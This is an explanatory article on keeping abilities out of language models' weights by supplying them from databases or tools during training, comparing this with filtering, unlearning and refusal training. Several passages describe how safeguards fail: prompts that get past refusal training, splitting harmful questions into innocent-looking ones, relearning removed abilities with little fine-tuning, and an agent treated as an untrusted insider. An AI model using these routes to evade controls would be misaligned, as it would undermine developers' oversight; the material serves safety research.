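# Keeping an ability out of a model by supplying it from outside during training

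## What it means to supply an ability from outside

A neural network learns what lowers its error during training, and developers can use this to keep a chosen ability out of it. They connect the network to something that already has the ability, such as a database, a calculator or a search program, and train it with that help in place. Learning the ability itself would then do less to lower the network's error.

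In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Wikipedia articles with database lookups inserted into the text. Where an article gives Napoleon's date of birth, the training text first contains a query (Napoleon, birth date), then the database's reply, "August 15, 1769", and then the date as it appears in the article. The model sees the reply just before it has to predict the date, so it can copy the date. A model trained on the plain article has to recall the date from its own memory. The database is the resource, meaning whatever supplies the ability from outside. Recalling birth dates is the withheld ability, meaning the one that the developers want the trained model not to contain.

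### Why the help weakens learning

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. For each token of training text, the training program computes a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on the next batch of text. Pretraining is the long first run over general text. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure to train the resulting model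 further for a particular task.

A resource makes its difference through the size of the gradient. The following numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose a question has ten possible answers. The model gives each answer i a score z_i, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If c is the correct answer, the loss is −log p_c, and differentiating it gives the push that one training example exerts on the correct answer's score:

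push on z_c = 1 − p_c

A model that can only guess gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, so the upward push on that answer's score is 0.9. If a resource has raised the probability to 0.99, the push is 0.01, ninety times smaller. The downward pushes on the wrong answers' scores add up to the same amount. The gradient for each weight is the sum of all these pushes, each multiplied by how strongly the weight affects that score. Other things equal, small pushes therefore mean a small gradient for every weight, including any that might have come to store the fact.

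Now suppose the database is useless in a quarter of cases, so that the model is back to guessing in those. The average push to memorise the fact is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 0.23, which is roughly a quarter of its full size. Nearly all of it comes from the failures, and in each failure the push is as strong as it would be with no database. A long enough training run may teach the fact through those cases alone. The figure of 0.99 also assumes that the model already knows how to use the database's reply. Early in training it does not, and storing the fact is then one way to lower the loss.

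Researchers know the same effect as a problem in training. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes what happens when training data contain several clues to the right answer and one is quicker to learn than the rest. Once the network handles an example using the quick clue, that example adds little to the gradient, so the network may not learn the slower clues. In a toy test with points on a plane, a slight shift of the points let a small network separate two classes by horizontal position alone. The network then ignored vertical position, even with longer training or a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). For a simplified, linear network with two coupled clues, the paper proves that strengthening the leading clue weakens the network's final response to the other. The paper proposes a way to counter the effect, but a developer who wants to withhold an ability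 wants to produce it, using the resource as the quick clue.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, observed the trade-off in a single network that could learn either by picking up a pattern from examples in its input or by slowly adjusting its weights. The network had to sort items into two categories. When one feature decided the category and the examples were grouped by category, the network inferred the rule from its input almost at once, made few errors and changed its weights little. When the category depended on two features together, the input was no longer enough, so the loss rose and the network learned by adjusting its weights instead. They point to a parallel in people, who learn a rule faster with working memory but retain it less firmly.

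The closest measured counterpart to the arithmetic above comes from *More Room for Language*, in which Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) pretrained small language models on about 400 million words of Wikipedia, blanking out some words for the models to restore. Some of the models also received a paraphrase of the complete passage, to simulate a database that always finds the right document. They then removed the paraphrases, put a simple linear layer in their place, and tested what the models knew on their own. This is a switch-off test, which measures a trained model on the withheld ability with the resource disconnected.

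On T-REx, a set of factual statements with a word missing, the model trained without help scored 53.6, and the same-sized model trained with perfect help scored 41.5. A model scores higher when it ranks the right word higher. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the paraphrases with random text, the score was 48.3. This restored 6.8 of the 12.1 points lost with perfect help, a larger share than the average push would suggest, probably because facts recur in the text and a model can learn one without seeing every occurrence unaided. Some of the 41.5 points that remained even with perfect help may come from guesswork, since the wording of a statement often narrows down the answer.

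The paraphrases also unintentionally weakened the model's ability to follow a long passage. Its score on LAMBADA, which tests this ability, fell from 46.0 to 37.5. Samuel and colleagues think the model had relied on the paraphrase to track long passages as well as to supply facts. Their largest model had only 98 million weights, very few by current standards, and they caution that the pattern could change in larger models.

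### Where the idea comes from

Training with a database began with a different purpose. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, wanted factual knowledge in a form that people could inspect, instead of spreading it through the weights of ever larger networks. Their system blanked out names and dates in a sentence, fetched documents from a large corpus such as Wikipedia, and predicted the missing words from the sentence and a document together:

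p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z, x) · p(z | x)

REALM calculates the probability of an answer y, given an input x, by adding up the probability of y given x and each document z, weighted by the chance that it retrieves z. Training makes it more likely to retrieve any document that makes the right word more probable than it would be on average. The system, which was not designed with safety in mind, beat earlier systems on three question-answering benchmarks by 4 to 16 percentage points.

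Some of REALM's engineering still matters for withholding. An untrained retriever fetches unrelated documents, so the model learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful signal from which to improve. A model that ignores the documents still has to learn the facts itself. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever on a simpler task. They also started the predicting network from the weights of BERT, an earlier language model that could already name the pound as the currency of the United Kingdom. REALM's weights therefore held facts before the database was added, so the database could not have kept those facts out. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, place REALM in a line with two later systems, RETRO and Atlas, which suggest that retrieval can move knowledge out of the weights and into external memory.

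A related idea arose separately in AI safety research. In 2019, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, suggested that building a search procedure into a system might leave the trained network with less need to develop its own.

### The resource as input and the resource as target

Everything so far assumes that the model receives the resource's output as an input, which it can read before answering. Developers can also use that output as a target that the model learns to match. This is called distillation, and it has the opposite effect, because it transfers the resource's ability into the model's weights.

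The same document can be taught to a model or supplied from outside, depending on whether the model has it in its prompt during training. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an internal memo from a fictional company, among other material. They ran a language model both as a teacher, which had the memo in its prompt, and as a student, which saw only the question. At each token, the loss measured the distance between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, and training reduced that distance so that the student could answer without the memo. Talaei and colleagues note that this distance also sets the size of each update. If the student had the memo too, it would make the same predictions as the teacher, because both start from the same weights. The loss would then be zero, and the student would learn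 nothing about the company.

Chess offers a larger example. The chess engine Stockfish finds its moves by searching through continuations, and a system that consults Stockfish for every move does not need to do that calculation itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead trained a network to reproduce Stockfish's annotations of chess positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) later followed the same method with a newer version of the engine. The DeepMind network had 270 million weights and, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, with no search program attached. The network may or may not do something like a search internally, but its weights hold playing strength that Stockfish needed search to produce.

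Distillation does not always succeed. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) describes a student agent with access to a store of past experience. With the store attached, the student succeeded 49% of the time, matching its teacher. When the researchers tried to train the same experience into the weights, the student performed only as well as an agent with no memory. So using a resource as a target risks putting the ability into the weights but does not guarantee it.

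One piece of text can also have both uses. The database's reply about Napoleon is an input for the words that follow it, but it is also part of the training text, so by default the loss would include it and the model would learn to answer the query unaided. Zhao and colleagues therefore leave the reply out of the loss, which is called loss masking. The loss still includes the date in the article's own sentence, but by then the answer is already in the model's input.

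### Keeping the resource or taking it away

Developers who keep an ability out of a model's weights may still intend the finished system to include the external resource that supplies it. The birth-date model still queries its database when in use, and its developers could make it forget a group of fictitious authors by deleting their entries, without further training. The facts are meant to be missing only from the weights, so anyone who can use both the model and the database can still get them.

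Developers may instead plan to remove the resource after training, leaving a system that lacks the ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one such method, gradient routing, which steers the learning of an unwanted ability into one portion of the network that developers can later delete. During training, that portion supplies the ability to the rest of the network. The document's standard for complete removal is that restoring the ability should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it.

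The two aims fail in different ways. A system that keeps its database can give the facts to the wrong person even if its weights contain none of them, so someone has to control access to the database. If the resource is removed, the result depends on what the remaining weights learned while it was there, for instance in cases where it did not help.

### Other ways to limit what a model can do

Data filtering removes the texts that would teach the ability before the model trains on them. Supplying the ability from outside leaves those texts in but removes much of the training pressure to learn the ability from them. Filtering also depends on recognising the right texts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its target material, but it removed over 8% of the training data, and more than half of what it removed was harmless.

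Unlearning alters a trained model to suppress or remove an ability it already has, whereas supplying the ability from outside during training is meant to stop it from forming. *DETER* (2026) divides unlearning methods into those that train on the model's outputs and those that work on its internal representations. According to Google DeepMind's document, it is contested whether any of these methods truly removes knowledge from the weights.

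Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying ability intact. A model that never learned the ability would do the task badly even if it agreed to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) relays an argument that such safety fine-tuning often amounts to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain, and that a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get past it.

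## Deciding what to withhold, from whom, and what to supply instead

Before choosing a resource, a developer must decide whom the restriction is meant to stop. A measure that stops a customer using a chat window may do nothing against someone with a copy of the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes misuse, in which a user directs a system to cause harm, from misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Withholding an ability can help against both, but under different conditions.

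### Users, holders of the weights, and the model itself

An ordinary user can only send prompts. To withhold an ability from this user, the developer needs weights that lack it under any prompt, and control over who can reach the resource that supplies it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that users be verified before a system gives them sensitive material, with an identity check for moderate risks and, in biology, a biosafety certificate for high ones. Judging each request only by its content can miss harmful ones, because an attacker can split a harmful question into several that look innocent, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. No one has trialled the scheme yet.

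Controlling the resource achieves little if the model can answer without it. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to query a knowledge base, and replaced the result with a failure marker in 10% of the training queries so that the models would learn to answer from memory when a query fails. This makes the system more dependable, but a user without access to the knowledge base can still get any fact the model learned in pretraining.

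Someone who holds a model's weights can train it further or connect it to a resource of their own. Withholding birth dates from this person is pointless, since any encyclopedia has them. If an ability has no public substitute, the protection depends on how much data and computation it takes to restore the ability by further training. The amount can be very small. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second key update, November 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Lacking the knowledge doesn't make a model hard to teach, either. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes tests in which models were suppressed on one set of forbidden material and then trained on a separate set. The models still acquired the forbidden ability, though somewhat less of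 it than they would have otherwise.

The model itself becomes the adversary when it acts as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools and little supervision. Google DeepMind's document borrows from computer security and treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, to be contained by access control and monitoring. An agent with an internet connection may not need the ability in its weights, because it could download a chess engine or write its own search program. The developer therefore has to restrict what the agent can reach and run, as well as what it has learned. But an agent cannot retrain itself unless someone gives it access to its weights and the computers to do it, so how hard the ability is to relearn matters less here than it does against a person with a copy of the model.

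### How much removal is enough

No method can stop someone with enough data and computation from restoring an ability, so Google DeepMind's April 2025 standard reasonably requires only that restoring it take about as much of both as creating it from scratch. If an ability takes little data and computation to create, a method can fully meet this standard and still delay an attacker by only an afternoon.

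*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) comes close to measuring this standard. The experiments compared chess models never trained on positions with the king in check against models that had learned to handle check and then had the skill removed. At the start, both groups assigned the same total probability to legal moves. When the researchers restored the missing training examples, the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as the others needed to relearn it, depending on the removal method. In models of SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, the ratio ranged from 4 to 11 for closing rings of atoms. These removal methods therefore fell short of DeepMind's standard by roughly a factor of ten.

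The researchers resumed ordinary chess training, still without examples of check, on models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on chosen examples instead of lowering it). Within 12 steps, their king-safety scores rose to between 0.81 and 0.91, while the score of models that had never had the skill moved by less than 0.03. This is the best argument in these results for preventing an ability from forming rather than removing it later.

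Prevention has to be nearly complete. Chess models trained with just 3% of the examples of check left in their data later needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models trained with none. An outside resource that fails in 3% of cases leaves a similarly small training signal, although nobody has shown that this reduces the later training needed by the same amount.

According to DeepMind's document, partial progress is still useful when the weights stay private. Outsiders then cannot train the model, so any traces of the ability that would let the model relearn it with little training do no harm unless a prompt can bring the ability out. The developer can also add monitoring and limits on access, which someone running a downloaded copy can leave out. Theft of the weights weakens this defence, as does any service that lets customers fine-tune the model, since those customers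 can do some of what a weight holder can.

### Whether the ability comes apart from the rest

*Position* (2026), a paper on what "machine unlearning" should mean, defines success as matching a model retrained without the unwanted data. If those data also helped the model learn something useful, the retrained model would lack that too, and so would any model that matches it. Supplying an ability from outside avoids part of this loss, because the texts stay in the training data and can still teach other things. But overlapping abilities are a problem here too, because a permitted task will go on training any internal process it shares with a withheld one.

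Isolated facts, such as a stranger's date of birth, are the easiest to separate because little else depends on them. But some facts can be inferred from others. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) gave members of the same invented family a shared birthplace, address and occupation. Models then needed fewer weights to store the facts, because they could predict many of them from a surname. Such a model could work out a withheld birthplace from a relative's.

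A narrow skill can also be separable if the developer can recognise every example that calls for it, as with check in chess. General planning is much harder to separate, because a model also plans when it writes a program, proves a theorem or organises an essay. A search program that supplies perfect chess moves removes the pressure to plan in chess but not in those other tasks. A built-in search procedure of the kind suggested in 2019 could remove that pressure more generally only if it helped with nearly every task that involves planning.

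Some dangerous knowledge is also used in legitimate science, which raises a different problem. Wybitul suggests breaking dangerous work into components, such as obtaining a pathogen, growing it and purifying it, and rating each by how often it is used for harmless purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it lists precursors as well as finished weapons. Wybitul concedes that some harmful work may consist entirely of components that harmless work also needs. Computer security may be an example, since Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability is valuable to legitimate users and also useful for attacks.

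Their update also reports early evidence that removing harmful knowledge from pretraining data works better against complex harmful behaviour, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple harmful behaviour, such as writing offensive text. A likely reason is that complex work needs many pieces of specialised knowledge and fails if some are missing, whereas a model can write an insult using ordinary language. The evidence is about filtering, but the same reasoning should apply to supplying an ability from outside, because it would be hard to build a resource that removed the model's need to learn common words.

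### What the model gains from the resource

A developer will accept the trouble of building a resource more readily if it also makes the model better. For facts, Houliston and colleagues prove that it can save a great many weights. They consider a table with a set of names N and a set of attributes A, such as birthplace, where each attribute a has a set V_a of possible values. A model with P weights of b bits each can take at most 2^(bP) different forms. To be able to memorise any possible table, it needs at least one form for each, which gives

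P ≥ (|N| / b) · Σ_a log₂|V_a|

The number of weights therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of names. In the experiments, each person had a birthplace with 7 possible values, a birth date with 16,800, an address with 213 and an occupation with 100, or about 31 bits in all. If a weight stores about 2 bits in practice, as earlier measurements suggest, a model needs at least 16 million weights to store these facts for a million people.

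A model that looks the facts up only has to recognise which attribute the question is about, copy the name into a query and copy the reply into its answer. Houliston and colleagues construct a network that does this with at most 8 transformer blocks (the repeated layers of a language model). Its number of weights grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on the number of names.

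The proof assumes that sentences follow fixed patterns, that questions and answers fit in the model's input, and that the database always returns the correct answer. It shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The memorising bound is for the worst case, where the facts have no pattern among them.

For withholding, the more important problem is that a model may store facts it doesn't need to store. A thousand facts of this kind would fit into about 4,000 weights, a tiny fraction of a model with billions, so limited capacity will not keep out a short list of dangerous facts. In the experiments, small models trained with the database memorised the answers when there were fewer than about 1,000 facts, and on new databases they did worse than a model giving the same answer every time. They learned a lookup procedure that worked on new databases only when trained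 with more facts. A developer with a short list to withhold should therefore probably train lookups on a much larger and more varied set of facts.

Singh and colleagues measured how much retrieval helps models of different sizes. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then tested them with document stores of increasing size. In the median case, a store with one token per weight gave 91% of the largest improvement they saw. Retrieval raised the probability of the right answer more in smaller models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests more in larger ones. Better retrieval helped on knowledge-heavy tasks but did little on others, and Singh and colleagues conclude that reasoning still needs capacity in the weights.

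These figures measure the benefit of adding a store after training, so they don't directly measure what stays out of the weights. For models with 728 million weights or more, a store made of text from their own pretraining data gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of a store of new text. So a model can gain a lot from looking up text it has already been trained on, and a large gain from an outside resource doesn't prove that the weights lack the ability.

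In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied what a network does with the capacity that lookup frees. They started from a network with 27 billion weights divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. They replaced some of the sub-networks with a large table in which the network looks up sequences of two or three tokens, keeping the total number of weights and the computation per token the same.

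The new network's score on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, rose from 48.8 to 50.7. Its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose more, from 50.9 to 55.9. An ordinary network uses several early layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one particular person. With the table doing such work, the fifth layer of the new network most resembled about the twelfth layer of the old one, which left more layers for everything else. The new network performed best when the table had 20 to 25% of the weights available for the split, and performance fell when the table had most of them.

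When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, the network kept 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests and 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. Factual knowledge therefore seems separable from reading ability, though losing the table also disrupts a network trained with it, which may exaggerate the drop in factual scores. The table is made of trained weights, so anyone who downloads the complete model has the facts. The freed capacity could also undermine a developer's attempt to withhold facts, if better reasoning lets the model reconstruct some of what it no longer stores.

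### When to filter instead

If no intended user needs the ability and the texts that teach it are easy to recognise, plain data filtering is the better choice. It needs no outside resource during training and no gate afterwards, and it doesn't depend on how often a lookup fails. Its advantage is greatest when the developer plans to release the weights, since filtered models resist misuse more robustly than models altered by unlearning, according to Bengio and colleagues. Filtering also suits a short list of dangerous facts, which a model might memorise despite the database.

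Supplying an ability from outside during training is better than filtering the data when the relevant texts also teach much that the model should learn, or when only some users should have the ability. A developer can also combine the two by filtering out plainly dangerous texts and supplying the ability while training on the rest. This makes most sense when filters miss material, which is hard to avoid in datasets as large as those used to train leading models.

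| Kind of ability | Suitable resource | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Many isolated facts | A database with controlled access | The model may memorise facts when lookups fail, or infer them from related facts |
| A narrow skill | A tool, or a removable part of the model | A small share of unaided examples may make the skill much cheaper to learn later |
| General planning | An external search program | Other tasks may go on training the same ability |
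| Knowledge shared with legitimate science | A removable part, available to verified users | Harmless work may need the same knowledge |

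## Supplying facts from a database

Isolated facts are easier than skills to separate from a model's other abilities, and the lookup method that supplied Napoleon's date of birth works for millions of facts. Zhao and colleagues call a model trained this way an LMLM, short for large (in later versions, limited) memory language model. They started from random weights, so their models, unlike REALM, held no facts before the database was introduced.

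### Preparing the training text

The method treats a fact as an entity (Napoleon), a relation (birth date) and a value (August 15, 1769). Wikipedia's prose isn't divided this way, so Zhao and colleagues had to find the facts in about 3 billion tokens of text and insert a query before each one. They had GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, annotate a small sample, then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to annotate the rest.

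Some of GPT-4o's queries were unusable because they contained details that the passage gives only later. GPT-4o had the whole passage in its input, but a language model writes from left to right and could not have produced such a query at that point. To remove these queries, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained a copy of the smaller model on the annotations and discarded the tenth of the queries that it predicted worst. They then trained the final annotator on the rest.

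The annotated facts form a database of 54.6 million entries about 9.5 million entities. The model does not search the database during training, because the annotator has already written each reply into the text, next to the words it came from. This avoids REALM's early trouble with irrelevant documents, but it also makes the method depend heavily on the annotator. If the annotator misses a fact, the sentence stays in the training text as plain prose, and the model learns from it as any other model would.

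### One sentence, piece by piece

After annotation, the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes the sequence below. The program trains the model to predict every piece except two.

| Text, in order | What it is | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | The article's own words | Yes |
| A marker that opens a lookup | Signal to the program | Yes |
| Napoleon | Entity | Yes |
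| A separator | Signal to the program | Yes |
| Birth date | Relation | Yes |
| A marker that requests the reply | Signal to the program | Yes |
| August 15, 1769 | The database's reply | No |
| A marker that closes the lookup | Signal to the program | No |
| August 15, 1769 | The article's own words | Yes |

The model uses the markers, the entity and the relation to learn when to look something up and how to phrase the query. Loss masking covers the reply and the closing marker, both of which the program inserts when the model is in use.

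The date in the last row does count towards the loss, so until a model learns to copy it from the reply, training pushes the model at full strength to memorise the date. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 124 to 382 million weights for eight passes through the corpus, and did not measure how much the models memorised before they learned to copy.

They did check how masking affects the model's ability to predict the replies themselves, in a separate fine-tuning experiment on facts about invented authors. Models trained with an ordinary loss quickly became good at predicting the replies, but with masking, the loss on those tokens stayed high throughout. This is good evidence that masking keeps the model from learning to answer its own queries, though the model may know more than the high loss suggests. A model that never trains on replies also never learns what a reply looks like, so it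 could predict them badly even if it could state the fact elsewhere.

### Looking facts up

When the finished model writes a query, the program pauses the model and converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then finds the database entry with the most similar embedding, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly, and inserts that entry's value into the text. If no entry is similar enough, it inserts the word "unknown", which the models weren't trained to handle.

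The database improved the 382-million-weight model's scores on both main factual tests. On T-REx, the model scored 58.1, while an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same articles without lookups, scored 52.0. (Zhao and colleagues count an answer as correct if the right word is among the first five that the model writes, so these scores are not comparable with the T-REx scores of Samuel and colleagues.) On FactScore, which measures the percentage of claims in a model's biographies that a reference source supports, the model with the database scored 31.9% and the ordinary model scored 14.0%.

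### What Co-LMLM changes

Many facts don't fit into an entity, a relation and a value, and a badly phrased query can miss an entry that exists. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems. Its database stores any short piece of text that states a fact. The model produces only an opening marker instead of a written query, and the program searches the database using the model's internal state at that marker, which is a list of numbers.

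The first part of the training loss is the usual one with the replies left out:

L_NTP(θ) = −Σ_{t∉M} log p(x_t | x_<t; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and x_<t for all the tokens before it. M is the set of masked positions, from the first token after an opening marker through the closing marker. The opening marker stays in the loss because the model has to learn when to look something up. The reply in the training text is often a reworded version of the fact, so the model learns to use a reply as well as repeat it.

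The second part teaches the model to search. A small language model writes a question for each fact, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and the model being trained converts the question into a vector q. Its internal state at the marker in the article gives another vector, f. For fact i in a batch of training examples, the loss is

ℓ_i = −log [ exp(f_i · q_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(f_i · q_k / τ) ]

The product f · q is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions, and τ is a constant, set to 0.07, that magnifies the differences. This is another softmax, used here to pick the right question for a fact from all the questions in the batch. Feldman and colleagues add a corresponding term that picks the right fact for each question, average the two into L_CL, and minimise L_NTP + 0.25 · L_CL.

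After training, they ran the model over the corpus again and saved its vector at every marker, together with the text of the fact. Wikipedia alone gave about 240 million entries. An improved version of the original LMLM method gave about 145 million from the same source, so the new method moves considerably more facts out of the text.

The paper's most capable model, Co-LMLM-360M-FW, has 360 million weights and was trained mainly on 90 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. With its database, it scored 36.9 on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, while the ordinary model scored 18.6. A version that wrote out its search questions in words scored 15.4.

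Co-LMLM's better search makes it harder to supervise in one respect. An operator can read an LMLM's query and block it before the database replies. In Co-LMLM the query is a list of numbers, so the operator has to control access by checking the reply or by removing entries in advance.

### What remains when the database is disconnected

Both groups ran switch-off tests, with these results for their largest models:

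| Model | Test | Ordinary model | With database | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382M | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| LMLM, 382M | FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Co-LMLM-360M-FW | TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Co-LMLM-360M-FW | PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Co-LMLM-360M-FW | T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM-360M-FW | FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Zhao and colleagues cite the fall from 58.1 to 38.5 as support for their claim that the model looks facts up instead of memorising them. That fall shows how much the system depends on its database. The 13.5-point gap between the ordinary model and LMLM with its database off is a better measure of what the training kept out of the weights. With the database off, the four sizes of LMLM scored 74 to 81% as high as the ordinary model on T-REx.

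A model can get some answers right by guessing, so these percentages do not mean that the weights hold three quarters of the facts. The retained share corrects for guessing by first subtracting the score of a model that could not have learned the facts, but neither group trained such a model.

Co-LMLM's result on TriviaQA is the clearest success, at half the ordinary model's score. On PopQA the gap of 1.6 points is smaller than the margin of error. The questions in this version of PopQA are about people and works whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month, and the ordinary model had probably learned little about them. Training on web pages instead of Wikipedia alone raised its TriviaQA score from 7.5 to 18.6 but its PopQA score only from 16.2 to 18.9. If most of the PopQA score is guesswork, the database had little knowledge to keep out of the model.

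Without its database, the model scored higher on FactScore than the ordinary model did, and the difference was even larger for the two Co-LMLM models trained only on Wikipedia (18.0 against 10.4 and 18.7 against 10.0). This doesn't necessarily mean the method failed, because FactScore measures the accuracy of the statements a model makes, and a biography with a few safe statements can score higher than one full of invented dates. Co-LMLM learned to write dates and names just after a database reply containing them, so with lookups blocked it may write more general statements, which are more often true.

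That explanation is conjecture. It fits the lower scores on TriviaQA and T-REx, which require a specific answer and so do not reward vagueness. With the database off, however, the two smaller original LMLMs scored higher on FactScore than their ordinary counterparts, while the two larger ones scored lower. Counting the names and dates in each biography would help show whether the explanation is right.

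### How facts get in although their tokens are masked

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. Neither group traced a remembered fact back to the training text it came from, but there is direct evidence for some of the ways facts get into the weights.

The best-documented problem is missed annotations. Feldman and colleagues checked their annotators on the opening sections of 25 Wikipedia articles, using Claude Opus 5 as the judge and checking several articles by hand. Of 723 facts, 19 (2.6%) had no annotation. This rate is low for a single mention, but well-known facts occur many times. If a corpus states a fact a hundred times and the misses are independent, two or three of those statements will go into training unmasked. In the chess experiments described earlier, leaving in 3% of the examples greatly reduced the training needed to learn the missing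 skill later. A developer withholding particular facts could reduce the risk by searching the corpus for the names involved and checking those passages separately.

The annotation instructions for Co-LMLM exclude from the database any fact that an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but include facts such as the date of the Battle of Gettysburg. Some of the facts the model can recall without its database are therefore ones its developers meant it to learn. The instructions sort facts by whether someone would search for them, so a developer worried about misuse would have to rewrite them to sort facts by danger.

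Co-LMLM's search training is another way that facts can enter the model. If the question written for a fact gives away the answer, or something the article reveals only later, the model can learn it from the question. Feldman and colleagues found this fault in about 2% of 790 annotations and say that it puts factual knowledge into the weights, but they did not measure how much.

The text around a masked value can also reveal it. An article with a man's occupation masked may still describe the matches he played in. An LMLM's queries may also reveal a value, because the model trains on the relation but not the value. When Zhao and colleagues asked two of their models for a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, both began by querying his "position", before the database had returned anything about him. The weights may already have linked his name with sport. An ordinary model of the same size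 as one of them described Ko Itakura as an ancient Japanese settlement. This single example is weak evidence, and neither group tested whether queries teach facts in this way.

Guessing from names very likely accounts for some of the scores, though this is also untested. A model with no information about a person may still infer a nationality from the surname. T-REx statements can also contain hints. One gives a man's name, year of birth and Indian nationality, and the model has to supply the missing word, "actor". Few occupations are common enough in Wikipedia to be likely answers. Correct guesses raise the switch-off score without any memory of the person, so they matter more for measuring what the model learned than for preventing it from learning.

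### Unreliable help and excessive help

Because the annotator misses some cases, the model sometimes has to work without the database. Samuel and colleagues' 2024 experiments with small models that fill in blanked-out words show how this can affect a model. The table gives the scores without paraphrases, including scores for an additional version trained with half of the paraphrases replaced by random text.

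| Help during training | T-REx | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| Paraphrases, half of them random text | 49.1 | 43.2 |
| Paraphrases, a quarter of them random text | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Paraphrases, all correct | 41.5 | 37.5 |

The model learned more facts itself when the database failed more often during training. Most of the increase came when the failure rate rose from zero to 25%. Raising the rate from 25% to 50% added only 0.8 points on T-REx, which could be chance, since there was only one model for each failure rate. A developer therefore cannot expect a resource that works three quarters of the time to keep out three quarters of what a perfect one would.

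With a quarter of the paraphrases replaced, the model had regained 56% of its lost score on T-REx but only 36% on LAMBADA, the test of following a long passage. Making the help less reliable is thus a poor way to protect general understanding, because the model recovers its knowledge of facts faster.

The loss on LAMBADA appeared at all three model sizes. Performance clearly improved when the researchers gave the paraphrases back during the test, which supports their view that the models had relied on the resource to track the passage. The same models became slightly better at grammar. On a test of recovering sentence structure, the largest model's score rose from 78.1 to 80.2. Retrieval hurt performance most on tasks that depend on how sentences relate to each other.

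LMLM and Co-LMLM may avoid most of this problem because their databases return only a few words about one fact. A reply of "August 15, 1769" doesn't help a model follow the rest of the article, so the model still has to learn to do that. Keeping replies narrow is a sensible precaution for anyone who wants to withhold only facts.

The evidence that general understanding survives is only moderately strong. On five tests of common sense and elementary science, Zhao and colleagues' largest LMLM averaged 37.8 and the ordinary model 37.7. Random guessing would give 30.7, so the ordinary model had little ability to lose. Feldman and colleagues' larger training run gives a better comparison, with Co-LMLM-360M-FW averaging 55.1 and the ordinary model 55.0. None of the five tests requires a model to follow a long passage, as LAMBADA does.

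Help can also be too weak to affect a model's predictions. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, added retrieval to a pretrained model with 345 million weights. They trained several versions, each with a different limit on how many tokens a retrieved passage could share with the preceding 64 tokens of input. When the limit was below 32, the passages made almost no difference to the model's predictions. When it was above 32, predictions improved sharply, but only after about 4,000 training steps, or half a million examples.

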